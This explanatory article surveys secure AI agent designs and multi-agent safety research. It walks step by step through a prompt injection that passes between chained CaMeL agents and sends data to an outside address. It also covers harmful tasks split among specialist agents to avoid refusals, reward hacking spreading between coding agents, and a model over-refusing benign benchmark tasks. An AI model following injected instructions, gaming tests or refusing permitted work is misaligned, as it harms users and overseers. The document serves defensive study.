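FIDES and SPA both had an attack success rate of zero, but SPA's policy was stricter. In the FIDES tests, the policy did not check whether the details of an action came from a trusted source, so it could allow a payment to an account number supplied by a stranger. SPA applies its integrity requirement to every input of an action. FIDES also tells its planning model when the policy has blocked an action, so the model can try another way to finish the task.

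The losses are also measured from different baselines. The 34-point loss for FIDES includes the effect of hiding text from an ordinary agent. The 24-point loss for SPA comes from the label checks alone, because the comparison agent already planned first and kept untrusted text from its planning model. Results for similar agents also vary between studies. With GPT-4o and no limit on its actions, the basic agent completed about 82% of tasks in the study by Costa and colleagues, counting every task equally, and 72% in the study by Kolluri and colleagues.

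*APPA* (2026) reports that another agent with information-flow control completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The paper used a different benchmark and a set of business workflows, so its higher figures do not show that its agent would outperform FIDES or SPA on the same tasks. Garby and colleagues likewise call comparisons across papers "indicative only".

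A valid frontier between performance and safety requires testing every design with the same tasks, model, attacks and policies. The comparison of four agents in the February 2026 study comes close to this, but it adds human approvals as a third measure. With GPT-5, Prudentia dominates the other three on task success and approvals, though not on running costs. With GPT-4o, no agent is best on both task success and approvals.

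### Whether such agents can do general work

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* argues that a fixed plan and a fixed policy are too rigid for general-purpose agents, because circumstances change while the agent works. A flight may sell out, or an error message may show that a task needs another tool. The agent then needs a new plan, and perhaps new permissions, but the information that justifies them may come from an untrusted source.

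How often this matters depends on the type of task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must see the data to know what to do next. It had to in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. Overall, this was about 20 of the 97 tasks. The agent can plan the calendar email without seeing the data, since the steps are the same whatever the calendar contains.

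Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents for specific applications instead. For an email and calendar assistant, they expect a sufficiently flexible plan to handle most requests, because outside text should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

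*Trident* aims to support changing tasks while keeping the separation. Like *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, it allows new plans and policy updates, and it refers ambiguous cases to the user. But Garby and colleagues point out that replanning can leak secrets. If an agent retries whenever a policy blocks it, each block can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

Their own answer to the objection is endorsement, which, unlike Prudentia's, does not involve the user. The model writes each endorsement into its program before it reads any untrusted data, so a reviewer can see where the program relaxes a rule. They tested this by running each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. Using Qwen3.7-plus, their agent completed 36 of the 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without it. These samples are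 small, but the extra successes are consistent with some tasks requiring the agent to act on a file that it cannot otherwise trust.

Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, though, the attack needed tools or files that would never appear in the agent's program, so a fixed program could stop it without labels. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's program had endorsed them. Without endorsement, the agent would have blocked the fraudulent payment but also the genuine one, because labels alone cannot distinguish between payment instructions that come from the same untrusted file.

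## Why safe parts can make an unsafe system

FIDES, Prudentia and SPA each protect a single agent, but developers increasingly build multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide a task and pass messages to one another. Developers can't test each agent once and then combine them freely, because a system of safe parts can still be unsafe. Accident researchers explained decades ago why this happens in power plants and aircraft, and two studies from 2026 show how it happens with AI agents.

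### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents starting from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and bring the system down.

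Such accidents require two properties. The first is complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways no designer expected and no operator can understand in time. The second is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part affects the others quickly and directly. Two office agents are tightly coupled if one misreads an invoice and the other pays it a second later. Delaying payments until the next morning gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake.

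Complexity grows faster than the number of parts. Five parts form 10 possible pairs and 20 parts form 190, so testing every part alone leaves most of the possible interactions untested. RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies Perrow's theory to aviation, adds that the interface between two parts can count as a part, so it can fail too.

Perrow recommended modules because they can keep a failure from spreading. Suppose ten agents each fail in 1% of weeks, independently. If any failure stops all ten, the whole system stops in about 9.6% of weeks. If modules contain the failures, each failure stops only a tenth of the work.

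A boundary between components contains a failure only if it blocks whatever carries the failure across. An online shop's payment module accepts only an order number and an amount, so little else can get in. Most AI agents accept ordinary language from one another, which can carry a mistake or an attacker's instruction as easily as a request.

Safety devices are parts too, and they add connections of their own. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation research, Perrow argued that they add as much risk as they remove. A device makes a system safer if it prevents more dangerous failures than it causes. If a plant has a dangerous failure in 1% of years and a device prevents 90% of these, the device helps as long as its own faults cause dangerous failures in less than 0.9% of years. The F-16's ground-collision system seems to prevent far more failures than it causes,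 so Perrow's claim is too strong as a general rule. Still, the system's developers took the risk of it causing harm seriously enough to rank "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

Collins writes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* that Perrow's advice was to stop adding complicated fixes and to limit the damage a failure can do. Loosening the coupling is another option, though Perrow wrote little about it.

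People often apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents too widely. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) treated the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the wreck of the Exxon Valdez as confirmation of his warnings. Perrow later wrote that none of the three was a normal accident, because managers had failed to act cautiously, and complexity and coupling only made the results worse. Other researchers doubt that normal accidents are inevitable, because air traffic control and aircraft carriers are complex and tightly coupled and still avoid most disasters.

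### Thirteen ways to arrange the same model

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) tested how multi-agent systems respond when a user asks for something harmful. The study compared 13 designs across web browser, desktop and programming environments. Each comparison kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the roles, connections and memory. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned safety, so every refusal came from the model's training.

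The simplest design is a single agent with all the tools. In most of the others, a coordinator reads the user's request and gives orders to other agents. An executor can use every tool, and in the step-by-step design it returns control to the coordinator after each action. A specialist can use only some of the tools, such as those for clicking or filling in forms. In a chain, agents pass work along in a fixed order, while peers hand it to one another without a coordinator.

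The table gives the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The browser test had 100 harmful and 42 benign tasks, and the coding test had 160 harmful and 50 benign ones.

| Design | Browser: harmful tasks completed | Browser: benign tasks completed | Coding: harmful tasks completed | Coding: benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58% |
| One executor, general goal | 5% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60% |
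| One executor, detailed plan | 5% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56% |
| Step-by-step executor | 3% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38% |
| Four specialists | 31% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Four specialists that see their own earlier reasoning | 32% | 95.2% | 21.2% | 44% |
| Four specialists with shared memory | 33% | 95.2% | 23.8% | 38% |
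| Chain of four | 16% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56% |
| Four peers | 7% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54% |
| Four peers that see their own earlier reasoning | 11% | 85.7% | 19.4% | 60% |
| Four peers with shared memory | 8% | 97.6% | 15.0% | 62% |

In the browser, splitting one agent into two specialists raised harmful completions from 10% to 38%, a difference of about five standard errors. Success on benign tasks also rose slightly, so a developer who measured only performance would have chosen the more dangerous system.

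Among the first seven designs, which differ only in how they divide the roles, the browser frontier consists of the step-by-step executor and the three specialists. Across all 13 designs, the peers with shared memory replace the three specialists on the frontier, because they completed just as many benign tasks and far fewer harmful ones. The step-by-step executor completed 3% of harmful tasks and 92.9% of benign ones, while the peers with shared memory completed 8% and 97.6%. The step-by-step executor dominates the single agent, so dividing the work can make a system safer.

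This frontier is less precise than it looks. The difference between 92.9% and 97.6% is two tasks (39 of 42 completed versus 41 of 42). The difference between 3% and 8% is five tasks out of 100, with a standard error of about 3 points. The test gives good reason to reject two specialists, but it can't settle the choice between the two designs on the frontier.

The frontier also depends on what counts as a violation. The table counts only harmful tasks that a system finished. Hagag and colleagues separately recorded tasks in which the system took a harmful step but did not reach the goal. Counting both gives violation rates of 14% for the step-by-step executor and 7% for the executor with a detailed plan. The two have the same success rate on benign tasks, so the step-by-step design is dominated under this broader measure.

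In the coding environment, the step-by-step executor had the highest benign success rate, 70%, but it completed 25% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for the single agent. It was the least safe of the four designs on the coding frontier, which also included the single agent, the executor with a general goal and the peers with shared memory. It was also on the browser frontier, but there it was the safest design. All 12 multi-agent designs completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in coding, compared with seven of the 12 in the browser.

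The peers with shared memory did fairly well in both tests, but on the desktop they had the worst result of all 13 designs, completing 18.2% of 44 harmful tasks compared with 4.5% for the single agent. GPT-4o completed almost none of the benign desktop tasks, so its desktop results give no useful frontier.

The best design also depends on the model's safety training. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model with better safety training, completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of harmful coding tasks under any design. In the browser, its single agent and its step-by-step executor both completed no harmful tasks, but the single agent completed 97.6% of benign tasks and the executor only 85.7%. The executor was the safest browser design for GPT-4o, but for GPT-5.4 the single agent dominated it. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 still completed between 6.8% and 15.9% of harmful tasks. Two models with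 weaker safety training completed far more harmful tasks when the work was split between two browser specialists. Qwen3-VL went from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%.

### What each agent can see

Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the danger to agents that see too little of the task. Suppose a user asks for a deceptive email. A single agent reads the whole request and may refuse it. In the specialist design, the coordinator turns the request into small instructions, such as filling in a field or clicking a button. The software starts a new conversation for each instruction, so the specialist never sees the original request. Most of the instructions look like routine office work.

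This can't be the whole explanation, because the coordinator did see the request. With the browser specialists, GPT-4o refused 40% to 45% of harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 75% as a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the coordinator divides the task without judging whether it is safe, and each specialist can judge only its own piece, so no agent evaluates the whole task.

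The results for peers and chains partly support this account. Browser peers can see the full goal, and they refused 78% of harmful tasks at the planning stage. In the coding chain, where agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program in turn, the early refusal rate was 8.1%, perhaps because each agent received what looked like a normal engineering specification from the one before.

If the main problem is each agent's limited view, giving every agent the full history of actions and reasoning should help. But with this shared memory, harmful completions by the four browser specialists went from 31% to 33%. Of the specialist and peer teams in the three environments, only the coding peers became consistently safer as they saw more. This isn't a decisive test, because the history may have lacked the user's original wording. In their summary of the study, Hagag and colleagues say they have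 no coherent theory of the effects and can't yet separate the role of limited views from other differences between the environments. They recommend testing each system in the setting where it will run.

Least privilege protects an agent against prompt injection by hiding material from it, but if the explanation is right, this also makes the agent less able to recognise that its own user is asking for something harmful. A separate monitor that reads the whole task might help with both problems, but the study did not test one.

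### How protected agents pass on an attack

An attacker who hides instructions in data can exploit the connections between agents even when each agent has its own protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this with CaMeL, a code-then-execute agent. CaMeL finalizes its program before it opens any untrusted data, so that data can't add an action. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

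They connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The user asked for a summary of job applications to go to a colleague, and the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database. The attack worked as follows:

1. The coordinator wrote a program that would get the applications from the database agent, summarise them and ask the messaging agent to send the summary.
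2. The database agent returned the applications. Its planning model never read them, and neither did the coordinator's.
3. The coordinator's program pasted the summary, which still contained the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent.
4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email that sent the data to an outside address.

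Every agent followed its own rules. The coordinator and the database agent ran the same programs as they did without the attack. The failure, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering, happened at the interface, where untrusted data became a trusted instruction.

They also proved that the problem is general for agents in a hierarchy, where each agent takes requests from one parent. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to fetch something and return it, or to use one tool's result in a request to another tool or agent. Suppose agent A can read an untrusted source. There are two cases:

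- If A has an agent below it, a user can ask A to read the source and base its request to that agent on the contents.
- If A has a parent, a user can ask the parent to call A once, and then call A again with a request that contains the first answer.

In both cases, an agent plans its actions after reading untrusted text. Any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source therefore lacks control-flow integrity as a system, even if every agent has it individually. The proof shows that some request breaks the guarantee, but not how often ordinary requests do.

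The repaired design, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels to the agents below it. The instruction channel carries a sentence such as "send the supplied text to the supplied recipient". The data channel carries the text and the recipient's name. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction, and its program handles the data through named variables. The software that runs these programs blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the data's labels attached when it moves to another agent.

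This restores the guarantee one level at a time. The user's request determines the coordinator's program, including every instruction the coordinator can send. Those instructions determine the programs of the agents below, and so on down the hierarchy. Untrusted data can still determine which existing branch a program takes, but it can't add a new one.

### The cost of protecting the whole system

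Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks with MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among two to four specialists under a coordinator. They tested each model on 97 tasks without attacks and 949 with attacks. In the table, "each" means every agent runs CaMeL separately, and "repaired" means multi-CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success: none | Each | Repaired | Task success: none | Each | Repaired |
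|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

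Protecting each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it stopped all but nine of 4,745 attacks. Those nine all succeeded through boundary laundering. The repair stopped them too, but it reduced task success by a further 8.7 points on average.

The case for the repair depends mostly on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain, because the measured benefit looks too small to justify the lost performance. With GPT-4.1, the repair prevented five successful attacks in 949 but lowered task success by 13.4 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, so protection only made it less useful in this test. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who knew about the weak interface could target it directly. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large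 public competition.

Performance fell less on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinator and four specialists handle work such as finding the sensors relevant to a machine fault. Protecting each agent lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The repair lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two.

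Results varied widely around these averages. Of the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 lost 5.4 points when each agent had protection, while Fable 5 lost 21.4, more than the older GPT-4.1 did. The repair lowered GPT-4.1's success by another 16.1 points but coincided with a gain of 6.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Peters-Gill and colleagues removed 29 of the original 141 tasks because the data needed to complete them did not exist. With the remaining 112 tasks per test, each success rate has a margin of error of about 6 to 9 points. The evidence that stronger models lose less is suggestive, but it comes from only five models.

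Refusals make the MultiAgentDojo results for Fable 5 hard to interpret. The model refused 52 of the 97 tasks although they contained no attack, possibly because it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks. It completed 67 tasks without protection in place, so some of the refusals must have occurred only in the protected designs. Protecting each agent reduces performance by 15.5 points across all tasks, but by 6.7 points when the 52 refused tasks are left out. The smaller figure is fairer if the refusals are a quirk of the benchmark, but it understates the loss if protection makes the model refuse more often.

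Most of the lost tasks failed because the programs were fixed and could not adapt, for example when the data showed that another step was needed. Some AssetOpsBench tasks failed in a way that fits Perrow's warning about safety devices. A specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or period. The coordinator's planning model had written its program before this answer arrived, so the program continued with the wrong data. The separation that blocks hidden instructions also prevented the coordinator from detecting the specialist's mistake.

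The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, not peers, shared memory or agents that pass information in a loop. The tests used no policies on where data may go, so they measured only whether attackers could add actions. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap in CaMeL's labels that Garby and colleagues illustrated with the bank customer. The proof applies to the design, and the current software may not always enforce it.

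### When one compromised agent persuades the others

An attacker who controls one agent can also try to use it to compromise the others. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* includes the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured one of these trade-offs in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent an instruction meant to make the group destroy equipment. Agents that accepted the instruction often reworded it before passing it on, so a filter for the original wording could miss it.

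The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One added a general safety instruction to every agent. The other, which they called a vaccine, gave every agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious message. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading.

They measured robustness as the share of simulations that did not end in an explosion. To measure cooperation, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

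| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents suspicious of one another, and cooperation fell by 26 to 35 points, the "security tax" of the title. On average, the active vaccine matched or beat every other option on both robustness and cooperation, so the loss came from a poor defence rather than an unavoidable trade-off. Its lead over the instructions was large in cooperation, but in robustness it was too small to be reliable with 180 simulations per defence.

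The best defence also varied by model. With GPT-4o mini, the passive vaccine left robustness at 50%, while the active one raised it to 86.1%. With GPT-3.5, the active vaccine seemed to lower robustness slightly. Peigné and colleagues tested only one laboratory, one harmful outcome and 12 simple attacks. They judged how well agents worked together by whether they accepted odd requests, which is only a rough measure because it doesn't show how much research the agents completed.

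How far a compromise spreads depends partly on how the agents are connected. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a 2026 survey, names the network's structure, its routing rules and shared memory as the main factors. Shared memory also makes recovery harder, because an attacker can plant something there for later use. Restarting the compromised agent doesn't remove it, and other agents may already have acted on it.

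Bad behaviour can also spread without an attacker. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies coding agents that learned in training to exploit the way tests work, a form of reward hacking. These strategies can pass from one agent to another as they collaborate. Multi-CaMeL would not necessarily stop this, because an agent trusts its parent's instructions, and the parent may be the one that is reward hacking.

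## Many narrow AI systems in place of one general agent

Most of the teams described above consisted of general models in different roles. Another approach is to build a system from AI services that each do one kind of job. Suppose a bakery owner wants to open a branch in Lisbon. The owner could give a general agent a bank account and the goal of making the branch profitable, then leave it running for years. Or the owner could use one service to translate the lease, another to forecast sales and a third to design the kitchen, and personally decide what to do with the results.

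### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for AI services in response to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues long-term goals. Such an agent would have reasons to resist shutdown and to gather money and computing power, because these help with almost any long-term goal. They would not help a service with a limited task, such as translating a lease by a deadline on a fixed budget.

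Drexler's argument starts from what people want AI to do, such as translate a text or design a spacecraft. No single job requires every skill, but people also need new services when their needs change. He pointed out that developing a service is itself a series of jobs, including defining the task, designing a system and testing it, and that AI can increasingly automate them. The development process as a whole then has the general ability, and no individual product needs it.

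Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. Human experts learn as they work, but a company can release a fixed version of an AI system, collect data from thousands of copies and use it to train a better version. Developers of self-driving cars already worked this way. A fixed version is easier to test than a system that changes itself during use. He concluded that self-modifying general agents would be harder to build and more dangerous than services, and no more useful.

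An AI system with a narrow job may still benefit from broad knowledge. Drexler gave the example of a translation service, which might use a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. He expected optimization for quality and efficiency to keep that knowledge focused on translation, because any other use of computing time would be waste. Components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". However, optimization focuses a system on whatever its developers measure, which may differ from the job they intended. This happened with the coding agents that learned to exploit their tests, even though they were strongly optimized.

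### Open agencies

In a later essay, Drexler described how services could handle large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. In this "open agency" model, the work goes through four stages:

1. People give a goal and a budget to several models, which propose different plans.
2. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one.
3. Separate agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own limits on time and money.
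4. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

This is a separation of duties, because the model that proposes a plan cannot approve it or carry it out. Drexler stressed that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so large general models could fill every role. But if every role used a copy of the same model, the critics might share the planner's blind spots, just as safety layers built on the same model might.

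Drexler did not recommend this structure for everything. He thought a single agent could be efficient and safe for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or board games.

### Assembling modules for one task

A 2025 proposal is based on just-in-time assembly in manufacturing, where factories bring parts together only when they need them. When a fairly weak base model received a task, software would attach the specialised modules that the task required, then detach them and reset the system afterwards. The bakery's translation module would therefore never be attached while the system was making payments.

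The resets are meant to interrupt long plans. An agent trying to bribe an official, for example, has to make an offer, wait for a reply and respond to it. If it loses its memory between those steps, it may be unable to continue. Microsoft used a mild form of this in 2023, when it limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns after long ones had led to threats and other strange behaviour.

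A reset works only if it removes everything from which the system could recover the plan. Long projects require notes and unfinished files, and a new copy of the system that reads them may resume the old plan along with the legitimate work. Clearing a conversation takes little compute, but the proposal also suggests periodically retraining parts of the model, which could take a lot.

Developers have built some of the necessary technology. *FlexMoRE* (2026) describes a public base model with six added modules, one each for mathematics, code, news, academic text, creative writing and Reddit posts. The news module needed 99.96% less memory than a full-sized module, and the mathematics module needed 31% less. On average, this system also outperformed an earlier one with full-sized modules. Small modules like these would be easy to swap, but the benchmark used the base model with all six attached,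 so it did not test the safety benefit of using the modules separately.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building AI without goals. Their "Scientist AI" would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions. It would be designed to explain the world, not to act in it or please people.

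Such a system could help human researchers or act as a guardrail for an agent. For example, before the bakery's agent signed a lease, the guardrail could estimate the probability that signing would cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Like the learned content filters described earlier, the guardrail would need a well-chosen threshold.

Even if the predictor has no goals, a system built around it can behave like an agent with goals. A short program could repeatedly ask the predictor which action would most increase the bakery's profits and then take that action. The design therefore needs limits on who can ask questions and what happens to the answers.

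Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists to build this kind of system. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 it had a formal safety case, a structured argument that the system would be safe. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development.

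The four designs withhold different things and have reached different stages.

| Design | What it withholds | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | Scope: each service does a bounded job | Common as products, though general models provide many of them |
| Open agency | Combined authority: no part plans, approves and acts | Parts of the pattern in use, such as separate planning and review |
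| Just-in-time assembly | Memory and persistence | Swappable modules exist, but the full cycle remains a proposal |
| Scientist AI | Goals | Under development |

### Whether agents outperform tools

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. One reason is economic. If a person needs five minutes to check each recommendation, checking 100 takes more than eight hours, which a competitor saves by letting its system act. The other reason is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, whereas a tool has to work with what it receives.

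Experience since then supports much of this. A coding agent that can run a program and read the error message has an obvious advantage over one that has to write the program in a single attempt. People now widely use agents for programming.

Drexler accepted part of the economic argument. He expected competition to push people into giving AI systems tactical control where speed matters, as in markets and on battlefields. He thought the pressure would be weaker for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, the decisions are less urgent, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. Checking can also be selective, as it was with the Prudentia agent.

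The two positions overlap, because Drexler's services can include agents. Branwen gives strong reasons to let a system take actions during a task, but weaker reasons to let it choose its own tasks, modify itself or pursue a goal for years. The bakery could benefit from having an agent spend an hour comparing builders without giving it permanent control of the business.

### Whether general learning beats designed structure

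Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a different objection in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built human knowledge into their systems, but general methods with more computing power outperformed them. By the same reasoning, a large model that learns the whole job should eventually outperform a system that engineers divide into specialised parts.

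*Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in tests of 23 language models on science questions. It compared a general Llama model with two models of the same size, built on the same base, with extra training in physics or chemistry. The general model matched or beat both in every area of science, including physics and chemistry. Adding more models to a group also usually made it worse than its best member, because the group could not reliably pick out the right answer. The comparison involved small models and only a few specialists, so it is a reason not to assume that specialists are better, but it does not prove that they are worse.

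Specialist models seem more useful when they process data that a general model handles poorly. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialised medical models in three clinical decision tasks. The combination did significantly better than either type alone, and they attributed the improvement to the specialist models' analysis of particular kinds of medical data.

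Sutton's argument is much weaker against the open agency model than against Drexler's original picture of specialised components. A rule that the planner cannot make payments does not determine how the planner reasons, so a developer can replace the planner's model with a more capable one and keep the rule. Such restrictions can still reduce performance, as the tests of FIDES and multi-CaMeL showed, but they do so by blocking useful information or actions rather than by building in outdated human knowledge.

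### Whether services can add up to an agent

Suppose the bakery uses separate services to set prices, choose advertisements and order flour, and its owner judges all three by monthly profit. Each service reacts to the others. Together they might pursue profit as persistently as a single agent and undo the owner's attempts to change direction, even though none of them has a plan for the business. Companies are an example of how a collection of limited parts can pursue goals that are hard to change.

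Drexler acknowledged this risk, writing that there is no clear line between agents and other systems, and that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He mainly proposed limiting each service's task and resources, using diverse systems that check one another, and avoiding arrangements known to cause problems. He also called for more research into when such behaviour appears.

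In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio wrote that agents in recent incidents had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents show that dividing work among several systems does not by itself prevent coordination. However, the agents involved had considerable freedom to act, and narrower systems such as a translator and a sales forecaster may not behave the same way.

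Critics of open agencies also argue that at least one part must be very capable, or the whole system will be too weak for difficult projects. The planner is the obvious candidate, and a planner that understands the world well enough to design a factory may also understand how to mislead the critics that check its plans. Drexler replies that the planner can only make proposals, which have to be clear enough for other systems to carry out. This helps if the critics can recognise a harmful plan, but less so if the plan is so complicated that they can only confirm that each step looks reasonable. The browser specialists tested by Hagag and colleagues also had this problem.

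### One agent against a team

Drexler claimed that services could provide general abilities without losing efficiency. Comparisons of single agents and teams test part of this claim. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total computing budget.

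The table shows average success rates for a single agent, a team with a coordinator, and a team whose members work separately before a program joins their answers. The figures marked "about" come from reported percentage changes.

| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Team without communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
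| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Across all the tasks and team designs, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% relative to a single agent, but the results included a gain of 81% in financial analysis and a loss of 70% in planning. Agents analysing a company could read its filings, the news and information about its operations in parallel, and a coordinator could combine what they found. In the planning task, which was set in Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, whereas a team spent much of its budget discussing those steps.

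Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. But the 45% threshold is only a rough guide. A team of peers scored 66.4% on the office tasks, slightly more than the single agent, while the coordinator worsened results on command-line tasks even though the single agent was below the threshold. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per model, so the difference between 52.2% and 50.6% in software repair is too small to matter.

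Other studies suggest that many reported advantages of teams come from using more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared five team designs with single agents on questions that require linking several facts. When both had the same reasoning budget, single agents matched or beat the teams, except when the single agents had enough trouble using the text they were given.

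*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six programs that automatically design teams of AI agents. Asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer usually worked better than these teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics with two of the strongest models.

Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a team by hand for a task about investors and share prices. One agent translated the question into a fixed format, others found the prices and did the calculations for each investor, and ordinary code compared the results. This team beat the automatically designed ones and offered a better balance of accuracy and cost than the single model, except with the older GPT-4o. The result shows that a good division of labour can help, but the researchers created the task to suit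 a team, so it isn't evidence that most tasks can be divided this well.

None of these comparisons tests Drexler's proposal directly. Kim and colleagues built their teams from copies of general models rather than narrow services, and they measured task success rather than safety. A system of services could also avoid the worst losses by sending a planning problem to a single planning service. The evidence does show that dividing work sometimes reduces performance, but not always.

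### Modular and end-to-end driving

In a traditional modular self-driving car, one component identifies objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans the car's path. In an end-to-end design, one neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. The modular design lets engineers inspect what each module passes to the next, but later modules can't use information that an earlier one discards.

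Tesla moved to an end-to-end design with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to its release notes from early 2024, a single neural network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a mixed design in December 2025. Its components train together as one large model, but they pass on recognisable information about objects and roads, and a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. That layer does a similar job to the monitors in runtime assurance.

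Both companies publish similarly favourable safety figures. Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. In late 2025, Tesla reported about one major collision per 5 million miles with its supervised system, compared with one per 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. That works out at 86% fewer collisions per mile.

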